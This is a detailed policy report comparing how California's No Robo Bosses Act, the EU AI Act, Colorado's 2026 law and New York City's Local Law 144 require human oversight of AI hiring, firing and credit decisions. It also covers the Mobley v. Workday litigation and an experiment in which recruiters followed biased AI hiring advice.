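California will soon have a separate rule for workers who are fired or disciplined. In October 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7, a broad bill on automated employment decisions. He called its restrictions overly broad and wanted to see first how well the privacy regulations worked, according to Elletson (2025) in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that a business coalition had objected to the bill treating contractors like employees.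 It also reports that Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, argued that workers needed protection from "unregulated robo-bosses".

On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. The privacy regulations' duties on automated decision-making technology had not yet begun, so he still had no evidence of how they worked. The new law leaves out hiring, promotion and independent contractors, and it doesn't require employers to give notice before using the software, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. In June the bill still covered "deactivation", the usual word for closing a gig worker's account, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026).

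From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it "primarily relies" on one, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output for the decision.

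National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software checks timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. The reviewer finds in her file that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't dismiss her based on that output. The article gives an earlier start date of 1 January.

This reviewer caught the mistake because she looked at the personnel file. The law would also have let her use only the timecards, which show the same absences that the software counted. The word "corroborate" is also unfortunate, because it implies that she should look for support for the software's conclusion. The law doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer can avoid the duty by arguing that a manager gave the output only modest weight.

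After the decision, the employer must send a separate notice saying that it relied primarily on the software and that a person corroborated the output, and naming someone to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. This law gives her no right to an appeal, but the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce it, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*. Unlike the privacy regulations, the law also covers public employers.

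Under SB 947 and the privacy regulations, an employee whose dismissal is reviewed more carefully will probably have fewer ways to challenge it afterwards. A private employer's reviewer who understands the output, studies the personnel file and can stop the dismissal will probably also pass the privacy regulations' test of human involvement. The software then doesn't count as ADMT, and the employee loses any opt-out or appeal under those regulations. If the reviewer checks only the timecards, the employer may satisfy SB 947 but fail the privacy test, and it then has to offer an opt-out or an appeal.

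## The EU AI Act's oversight duties compared with Colorado's rules

Colorado and California regulate what a company owes the people its software assesses. The EU modelled its AI Act, adopted in 2024, largely on product safety law, so most of the Act's duties concern the software. The developer of a high-risk system must build it so that a person can oversee it, and the employer or bank that uses it must appoint someone competent to do so. People affected by a decision can ask for an explanation, but the Act doesn't entitle them to refuse the software beforehand or to have someone reconsider the decision afterwards.

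### Which systems count as high-risk

An AI system used for decisions about people is high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its intended use. The table compares that list with Colorado's 2026 law, SB 26-189. The EU column follows Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked.

| Decision | EU high-risk list | Colorado's 2026 law |
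|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes, including targeted job adverts | Yes, but not advertising |
| Promotion and dismissal | Yes, including platform workers | Employees only |
| Credit | Creditworthiness and credit scores, except fraud detection | Financial and lending services, except fraud prevention |
| Insurance | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance | All kinds, though insurers that follow a separate state statute count as complying |
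| Renting or buying a home | No | Yes |
| Public benefits | Yes | On the list, but the state says its agencies and local governments are outside the law |

A tenant turned down by a private landlord's software has rights in Colorado but none under the AI Act. Benefit claimants and drivers like those who sued Uber in Amsterdam have rights under the AI Act but not in Colorado.

The EU list applies only to AI systems, which the Act defines as software that infers from its input how to produce an output. A "kill question" that rejects applicants who lack the right to work applies a rule a person wrote, so it falls outside the Act. Colorado's wider definition could include such a question, because it covers almost any computation on personal data whose output contributes to a decision about someone.

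Article 6(3) of the AI Act makes an exception for minor tasks. A developer can treat a system as not high-risk, even though its use is on the list, if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also do one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications
- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's notes
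- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by translating documents.

The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical hiring tool that extracts information from CVs, converts it into a form that software can compare with the job description, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist. A product that only extracted the information might qualify as preparatory, but one that also scores applicants' suitability is profiling them, so it stays high-risk however little weight the employer gives the score. In Colorado, a score that played only a trivial part in a decision would not bring that decision under the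 law.

The developer decides whether its own product qualifies for the exception. It must document its reasoning before selling the product and register the product in an EU database. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which kept the registration duty but removed the short summary of the developer's reasons from the entry. A rejected applicant who suspects that a developer wrongly claimed the exception can therefore find the claim in the database but not the reasons for it. An authority can still request the developer's full assessment, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

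### What Article 14 requires of the developer

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly risks that remain despite the Act's other safeguards. The developer can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The reference page *EU AI Act human oversight* lists five abilities that they must give the overseer.

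Suppose a recruiter oversees a tool that gives each applicant a fit score. She must be able to understand what the tool can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. The developer could warn her that the tool misreads career breaks, and show her a chart of the weekly rejection rate so that she would notice a jump from 60% to 85%.

A developer may not know enough about its own product to give her this information. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's compliance and software teams, examined hiring tools built on another company's general-purpose AI model. They warn that if information about the model is missing, the developer may be unable to prove compliance and the employer may be unable to oversee the tool properly. The Act requires the model's supplier and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer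 needs. A small developer will have little bargaining power against a large model company, but it can cite this duty.

The recruiter must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. The article singles out systems that give information or recommendations to human decision-makers, as most hiring and credit tools do. *Human Oversight*, aai-institute's engineering guide to the Act, says a developer could meet this duty through features of the system, instructions or staff training. Article 14 doesn't rank these measures, so one developer might hide the score until the recruiter has recorded her own view, while another might put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual.

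Making recruiters aware of automation bias is also a modest aim, since they can know about it and still follow a wrong score. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a developer would have to test whether recruiters using its interface catch more of the tool's mistakes. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system but sets no minimum for how many errors they should catch.

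The recruiter must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 could mean that an applicant has a 62% chance of passing the interview, or that the applicant did better than 62% of the others. If the tool is good and only 5% of applicants pass, the two readings would lead to very different decisions. Some tools are easier to explain than others. Punzi and colleagues note that older tools based on weighted keywords are comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning. A recruiter can see that such a tool missed the word "bookkeeping", but a tool that compares whole CVs numerically may give the recruiter nothing similar to check.

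The reviewer must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. If the tool's screen shows her only the top 20 of 500 applicants, she can reject someone it recommended but can't advance the applicant it ranked 21st. To override the tool's rejections too, she needs access to the other 480 files.

The closest the AI Act comes to an opt-out is the overseer's power not to use the system. If an applicant with a speech impairment writes that a video assessment will misjudge him, the recruiter must be able to decide not to use it. The AI Act doesn't require her to grant his request, though disability law may.

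Finally, the person overseeing the system must be able to intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. For a hiring tool, a safe state presumably means that undecided applications stay in the queue and the tool sends no more rejections, including any it has already prepared.

Article 14 gives the overseer these powers but generally doesn't require her to examine every case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no similar requirement for hiring and credit. An employer could therefore let the software reject 9,900 applicants while one trained overseer watches the overall results and opens a few files, and this could satisfy Article 14 if the measures were proportionate to the risk. Most of those rejections would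 still be solely automated decisions under the GDPR, so appointing an overseer under the AI Act doesn't exempt an employer from Article 22.

### What the employer or bank has to do

Article 26 of the AI Act contains the deployer's duties. An employer or bank must:

- follow the developer's instructions for using the system
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
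- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the developer and the authorities if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them
- tell people that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

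An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace.

The requirement for "support" goes beyond the person's qualifications and could matter a lot, because even an experienced recruiter with full authority can't oversee a tool properly if she has 400 files to clear by the evening. "Support" could reasonably be read to include enough time, but Article 26 doesn't mention time, and it leaves employers free to organise their own staff. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review is more specific, requiring the reviewer to consider the primary evidence and not default to the output. Article 26 doesn't specify how the overseer should reach a view on a particular applicant.

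The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened a more general training duty in Article 4. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who use AI had a sufficient understanding of it. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Its preamble explains that a strict duty did not suit every company and placed an extra burden on smaller ones. The change didn't affect Article 26, so overseers of high-risk systems will still need proper training.

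Before using a credit-scoring system, a bank must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights under Article 27, a duty private employers usually don't have. The same applies to life and health insurers and to public bodies. The assessment must describe the risks to the people affected, the human oversight, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The bank may therefore have a complaints procedure, but Article 27 doesn't entitle a borrower to any particular answer. The Omnibus lets the bank reuse parts of its existing GDPR impact assessment.

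An employer can also legally become the developer. If its managers start using a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, they have given the chatbot a high-risk use, and under Article 25 the employer may take on the developer's duties, including those in Article 14. The chatbot's maker must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a clause would leave the employer responsible for designing oversight of a model it knows little about.

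The result is partly similar in Colorado, where the law excludes chatbots if nobody intends to use them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid it. An employer that deliberately ranks CVs with a chatbot would probably fall outside that exclusion, so it would owe applicants notices and reviews but would not have to redesign the software. The chatbot's maker would owe the employer no documentation if the maker had never marketed, configured or licensed the chatbot for this purpose. The employer would then have trouble explaining the output to its own reviewer, which may be the best reason not to use the chatbot this way.

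### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to *EU AI Act Decoded*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, this right applies only when the deployer based the decision on output from a high-risk system in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can restrict the right.

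Article 86 applies even when a decision isn't solely automated, which is its main advantage over the GDPR. An employer that adds a hurried human decision may avoid the GDPR's Article 22, but it still owes an explanation under Article 86 if the recruiter relied on the score.

Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decisions, questions how much the new right adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but argues that it can still be useful. After the CJEU's Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the likely division is that the GDPR covers solely automated decisions and Article 86 covers decisions in which a person took part. An applicant can't tell from a rejection email which kind she received, so she would do best to cite both laws in her request.

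BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively. That is a sensible test of the explanation's content, but Article 86 provides no way to make the challenge and sets no deadline for the explanation. An employer could tell an applicant that the tool counted her two-year career break against her. If she wrote back that she had spent those years on parental leave, the AI Act would not require anyone to read her letter, and the employer could leave the rejection in place. She might still have a good discrimination claim.

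Colorado's statute has the opposite weakness, since it provides for a review but doesn't expressly require the company to give reasons.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, credit, insurance and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The new dates apply to Articles 14, 26 and 27. Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, eleven months before the Annex III date.

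The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus postponed most of Chapter III of the Act, but the European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX. Read on its own, Article 86 has therefore applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. An applicant who asks for an explanation now loses nothing by citing Article 86, but the employer will probably reply that it doesn't apply yet.

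Many older systems may never have to comply. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus preamble explains that the relevant date is when the developer first put that type and model on the market. An employer could buy a hiring tool in 2029 and have none of the Act's oversight duties, provided the developer first sold the same model in 2027 and hasn't significantly changed its design since. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

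Hiring software changes often, so many developers will probably lose the EU AI Act's exemption for older software within a few years. The exemption still gives them a reason to release products before December 2027 and to describe later changes as minor. Colorado's law covers both old and new software.

The EU said the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the Act were not ready on time. The standards matter because Article 14 is so general. A developer that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Without one, the developer has to decide for itself what "effectively overseen" means for a credit model, and defend its answer if an authority disagrees.

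The Commission must also issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Under the Omnibus, these must now cover the deployer's duties in Article 26, but there is no deadline for that part. Separate guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance firm. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has produced its own guide to Article 14, the *Human oversight guideline*. A national guide can help a developer design its product, but it doesn't carry the same legal presumption as a harmonised standard.

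### A rejected applicant in Lyon and in Denver

Suppose a retailer advertises trainee jobs in Lyon and Denver in March 2028 and uses the same new tool in both cities to score how well applicants fit the job. The retailer rejects a graduate with a low score in each city. A recruiter looked at each application along with the score, so the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions don't apply in Lyon.

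In Lyon, the developer and the retailer should have met most of their duties under the AI Act before the graduate applied. The developer had to build the tool so that someone could oversee it, and the retailer had to train an overseer and give that person authority, all without the graduate having to ask. The retailer also had to tell the graduate that it was using the tool. After the rejection, she can ask for an explanation, but the Act doesn't entitle her to have anyone look at her application again.

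In Denver, the retailer has to inform the graduate before and after the decision. If she asks for a review, a trained person must reconsider her application, unless the retailer can show that this would not be commercially reasonable. But Colorado's statute doesn't require anyone to monitor the tool while it processes applications.

The difference between the two laws matters if a hiring tool has a fault that affects many people. Suppose it gives low scores to everyone with a career break, and 500 applicants have one. Under Colorado's rules, 20 of them might ask for a review and ten might succeed, while the other 480 would never learn that something was wrong. Under the EU AI Act, an overseer could notice the pattern and suspend the tool before it harmed most of them. If the overseer missed it, the Act would give none of the 500 a way to have their own rejection corrected.

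The AI Act contains no right to opt out, and Colorado's right to opt out of profiling excludes job applicants. The nearest European counterpart is in the GDPR. Its Article 22 forbids some solely automated decisions whether or not anyone objects, and if the employer relies on consent, the applicant can withhold it. Article 21 lets people object, for reasons relating to their particular situation, to profiling that an organisation justifies by its legitimate interests or a public task. The organisation must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The Omnibus confirms that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from a few specific provisions.

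Enforcement also differs. The Lyon graduate can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. If the same company or corporate group made both the tool and the general-purpose model behind it, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the developer, while the national authority still supervises the retailer. Breaches of Article 14 or 26 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't list Article 86 among the duties subject to those fines, so penalties for refusing an explanation will depend mainly on national law.

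A public body that enforces equality law can also get documents about the tool from the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the developer or the retailer if necessary. This could help the Lyon graduate more than her own request for an explanation, because the documents may show how the tool treats other people with career breaks. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the 2026 law.

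### A declined borrower

Suppose the borrower who scored 670 after an illness applies to a bank in the EU. The bank's credit model is a high-risk system under the Act. If the bank built the model, it is both developer and deployer, so it has to design the oversight and carry it out. It must also assess the model's effect on fundamental rights. The authority that supervises banks will normally enforce these duties. The bank meets its duty to monitor the model by following financial-sector rules on internal governance, so a borrower is unlikely to see much of this oversight.

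None of this ensures that the bank considers the borrower's illness. The model may be working as its designers intended, in which case the overseer has no fault to report. The overseer can override the score of 670 if she learns about the illness, but the AI Act doesn't give the borrower a way to tell her. The GDPR does provide one if the refusal was solely automated. If a credit agency produced the score and the bank draws strongly on it, the SCHUFA judgment may also give the borrower rights against the agency.

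The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 gives consumers a more specific right to human intervention whenever a lender's assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision. They can get an explanation, give their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Member states were due to apply the directive through their national laws from 20 November 2026. For consumer loans, this is much closer to Colorado's right to a review than anything in the AI Act, but rejected job applicants have no equivalent right.

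In Colorado, the borrower can't opt out of being scored, but she can ask the bank for a review under the 2026 law. The bank would struggle to argue that reading one hospital letter was commercially unreasonable.

### One process for both laws

A company that hires or lends in both the EU and Colorado can use much of the same process for both laws. It needs trained people with authority to overrule the software, documentation they can understand, and records of what they did. The table shows what it has to add for each law.

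| Shared element | Added for the EU | Added for Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Trained people with authority | They oversee the system while it is in use and can stop it | They reconsider individual cases on request, using the primary evidence |
| Documentation from the developer | The system itself must make oversight possible | The developer must tell the deployer if it withholds information |
| Records | Automatic logs for at least six months | Records that show compliance for at least three years after the decision |
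| Information for the individual | An explanation on request | A disclosure within 30 days of an adverse outcome, without a request |

Documentation is the easiest part of compliance to share between the EU and Colorado. Colorado requires developers to describe a tool's intended uses, known limitations and kinds of training data, and to include instructions for monitoring and human review. A European instruction manual will cover much of this because it has to explain the system's limits and oversight measures. A developer selling in both markets will probably write one set of documents, so employers in Colorado may benefit from oversight features that their own law doesn't require.

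Keeping all records for three years would satisfy the minimum retention periods under both the EU AI Act and Colorado's rules, but the GDPR forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A company should therefore not automatically apply Colorado's period to a French applicant's file.

Staffing is the hardest part of the two laws' requirements to combine. If Colorado's adopted rules keep the August draft's preference for an independent reviewer, a recruiter who oversees the tool day to day and approves its rejections shouldn't also hear appeals against those rejections. Even a small company would then need at least two trained people.

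The reviewer in Denver and the overseer in Lyon should share their findings. If the reviewer overturns eight of ten rejections involving career breaks, the overseer has good reason to suspect a fault in the tool and check everyone else it rejected on those grounds. Neither the EU AI Act nor Colorado's law expressly requires the company to pass that information on, but a European deployer that ignored it would have trouble showing that it had monitored the system properly.

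## New York City's hiring law and the Workday lawsuit

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to have some hiring tools tested for bias before using them. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a human overseer might notice that a tool marks down everyone with a career break. The New York law applies only if the tool plays a large enough part in the decision, so an employer can cite its recruiters' role as a reason not to comply. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination lawsuit by rejected job applicants, Workday, a Californian recruitment software company, similarly argues that its customers made the decisions the applicants are challenging.

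### The audit and the notice

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers hiring and promotion. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results and notified candidates who live in the city.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get its "impact ratio". If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool, but anyone who sues it for discrimination can use that ratio as evidence.

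The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. It also measures the tool's selections, not the recruiters', so it can't show whether a recruiter who reviewed the rejected women corrected any of the tool's decisions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave a lot to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

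Employers must give candidates the notice at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. Data & Society, a research institute, describes this as a right to request alternative methods in its comment on the draft rules, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

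Under New York City's hiring law, applicants can ask for an alternative to the automated assessment, but the city's final rules don't require employers to provide one. An applicant with a speech impairment may be entitled to an accommodation under disability law. But if an applicant asks for a recruiter to assess her only because she distrusts the software, the employer can refuse.

### How recruiters can take a tool outside the law

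The law covers a tool only if the employer uses its score, classification or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. Those words could easily describe a ranking that a recruiter reads before choosing whom to interview. The city's rules narrowed them to three situations, in which the employer:

- relies solely on the output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
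- uses the output to override a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgment.

Suppose an employer gives a fit score 30% of the weight and a recruiter's marks for the applicant's CV and written answers 35% each. The score isn't the only factor, counts for less than either mark, and isn't used to overrule the recruiter, so the employer can conclude that it needs no audit or notice.

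The fit score may still determine who gets an interview. If the recruiter gives nearly everyone between 70 and 75 on both of her marks, those marks can separate two of those applicants by at most 3.5 points out of 100, while fit scores that range from 20 to 95 can separate them by 22.5 points.

An employer without a formula can avoid the city's law even more easily. Its recruiters can say they considered the whole application, and nobody can measure how much weight they gave the score. Because of automation bias, they may underestimate that weight without realizing it. Colorado's 2026 law would be harder to avoid this way because its threshold is lower.

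In New York City, employers decide for themselves whether the hiring law covers their use of a tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes this discretion as "unfettered".

### Missing audits and weak enforcement

Employers published only nineteen audits in the law's first six months, according to the same paper. At least 116 were public by early November 2024, still a small number for a city with so many large employers.

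An employer that hasn't posted an audit isn't necessarily breaking the law. It may not use hiring software, may have concluded that its recruiters' involvement puts the tool outside the law, or may be ignoring the law, and its website looks the same in all three cases. *Null Compliance*, a study of the law by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), is named for this problem. Telling these cases apart requires finding out whether the employer uses a score and what its recruiters do with it.

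The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 an audit by the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and problems with how it handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the department had found one. Some of the employers might have argued that the law didn't cover their tools.

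The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. Complaints won't reveal many of these employers, because applicants who received no notice don't know that software scored them.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better inspections could catch employers that plainly rely on a score and post nothing. They would do less about an employer that gives the score 30% of the weight, because the rules don't require that employer to get an audit.

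### A rejection at 1:50 a.m.

Few people have sued over hiring software, and experts think this may be because many applicants don't know employers use it, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, suspected that employers were using it from the pattern of his rejections, and he sued Workday in 2023.

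Mobley alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and that every application failed even though he was qualified. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes some of these applications. While working for Hewlett Packard as a contractor, he applied for a job there with requirements that allegedly matched those of his existing role, and was rejected the next month. He applied to another company, Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

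No court has found that Workday's software rejected Mobley or discriminated against him. When Judge Rita Lin let the case continue in July 2024, she had to assume his factual allegations were true and decide whether they amounted to a plausible claim. She thought the number and timing of the rejections supported an inference that software had made them.

*Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, cautions that the 1:50 a.m. rejection may have another explanation. For example, Unum might have set up its own "kill question", in which case the employer's rule, rather than a Workday model, would have caused the automatic rejection.

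### The software company as the employers' agent

American discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. Mobley's theory is that employers made Workday their agent by handing it part of their hiring, so he can sue it directly. Lin found this plausible because Workday's tools allegedly rejected some candidates and recommended others, which is traditionally an employer's job. In her view, it made no difference whether an employer delegates that job to a person or to software.

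She did not extend this to all software. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over forty, the company that made the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that nobody could sue the employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew about the design. If the vendor weren't liable either, it seemed nobody would be. The CJEU had a similar worry in SCHUFA about decisions split between two companies.

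Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. She also dismissed the claim that it was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself. His federal case now depends on disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent.

### Workday's reply that its customers decide

Workday denies the allegations. A spokesperson told ITPro that the company's tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep "full control" (*'The claims in the suit are false'*). Workday also says that its software looks only at job qualifications and that the company rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups.

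Lin considered an early version of this argument in May 2025, when Mobley asked to invite other applicants over forty to join his age claim. Workday argued that it didn't recommend or screen out anyone, apparently because its software couldn't reject people unless the employer took some part. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low.

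Lin answered in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that taking part in a decision covers more than automatically rejecting people. An applicant rated "low" could therefore belong to the group even if a recruiter made the final choice.

On this view, the harm comes before the recruiter decides. If the software unfairly gives older applicants low ratings, they are at a disadvantage as soon as she sees the list. She may open the "strong" applications first and fill her interview slots before she reaches the others. The ratings would then have determined whose applications she read, even though she rejected no one because of a rating.

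Lin let the group go ahead regardless of how much weight each employer gave the ratings. Under New York City's rules, that weight can determine whether the law applies.

The 2025 ruling was preliminary, and the standard of proof was low. It excluded people whom the software had sorted only by criteria the employer chose. Lin also left Workday free to show later that its AI doesn't work the same way for every customer.

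### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling that allowed the applicants' disparate impact claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

In June she allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed even for applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and maintains its tools there. She also kept a claim that the software filters people out by "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps, which could affect people who have been ill or have a disability. She dismissed a claim about discrimination against Asian Americans on procedural grounds, ITPro reports. None of these rulings decides whether the software is biased.

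In May a magistrate judge denied the applicants access to Workday's bias-testing data, ruling that attorney-client privilege protects it because Workday's lawyers had curated and used it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday can therefore say publicly that it tests its products without giving the applicants the results. This makes New York City's published audits look more valuable, although they wouldn't help much with the age claim because they cover only sex and race.

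### Whether applicants can sue as a group

More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by October, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In September, the applicants also asked Lin to certify a class action over age, sex, disability and race, Hoff reported in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026). According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they contend that Workday's tools apply the same screening logic across employers, so one trial could decide whether that logic is biased.

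On 10 November Workday asked Lin to refuse the class action and break up the age group. It describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that because each customer switches on and configures the features and has its own recruiters, a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

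Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 applicants. In their own statements, the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, it weakens any inference from rejections alone, including Mobley's.

It doesn't show that the software is fair, though. That would require comparing older and younger applicants at the employers that used it. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it. The missing data hurts the applicants more than Workday, because the applicants have to prove the disparity.

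If Lin accepts the argument that recruiters' decisions differ too much from job to job, human involvement will have protected Workday without anyone showing that a recruiter corrected a rating or even considered anything else. According to Infobae, Workday wants her to dismiss the age claims but leave each person free to sue individually. The applicants say individual lawsuits are too expensive and complex to be realistic. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not prove that its reviewers had done anything meaningful, but an American applicant suing alone would have to prove that the software disadvantaged people like her, using records that the employer and Workday hold.

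## Experiments on recruiters and lenders who see AI recommendations

In a lawsuit such as Mobley's, it is hard to find out whether recruiters corrected a biased rating, because nobody knows whom they would have chosen without it. In an experiment, researchers can ask people to choose between applicants with and without seeing an AI recommendation, and measure how much their choices change.

### Biased advice about equally good candidates

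Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), gave a hiring task to 528 people in the United States. Each read a job description and five CVs, all from men, and had four minutes to pick three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked beforehand that these four CVs were about equally strong. They included a fifth, plainly unqualified candidate to disguise the purpose of the experiment and catch participants who weren't paying attention.

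The participants did this four times, first without advice and then with three AI recommendations in random order. The neutral recommendation named one white and one non-white candidate, the moderately biased one favored one race, and the severely biased one named only candidates of one race. The researchers simulated the AI but took the moderate level of bias from tests of three real language models. The table gives their estimates for well-paid jobs such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

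| Advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed almost no racial preference in these jobs when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the advice was biased, they matched it closely, whichever race it favoured. For low-paid jobs such as housekeeper, they followed severely biased advice in about 85% of choices.

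In the 90% figure, "favouring white candidates" means giving them two of the three interviews. The researchers discarded any round in which someone picked the unqualified man, so every remaining choice contained two candidates of one race and one of the other. Severely biased advice therefore didn't shut out the other race completely, but it largely determined which race got the extra interview.

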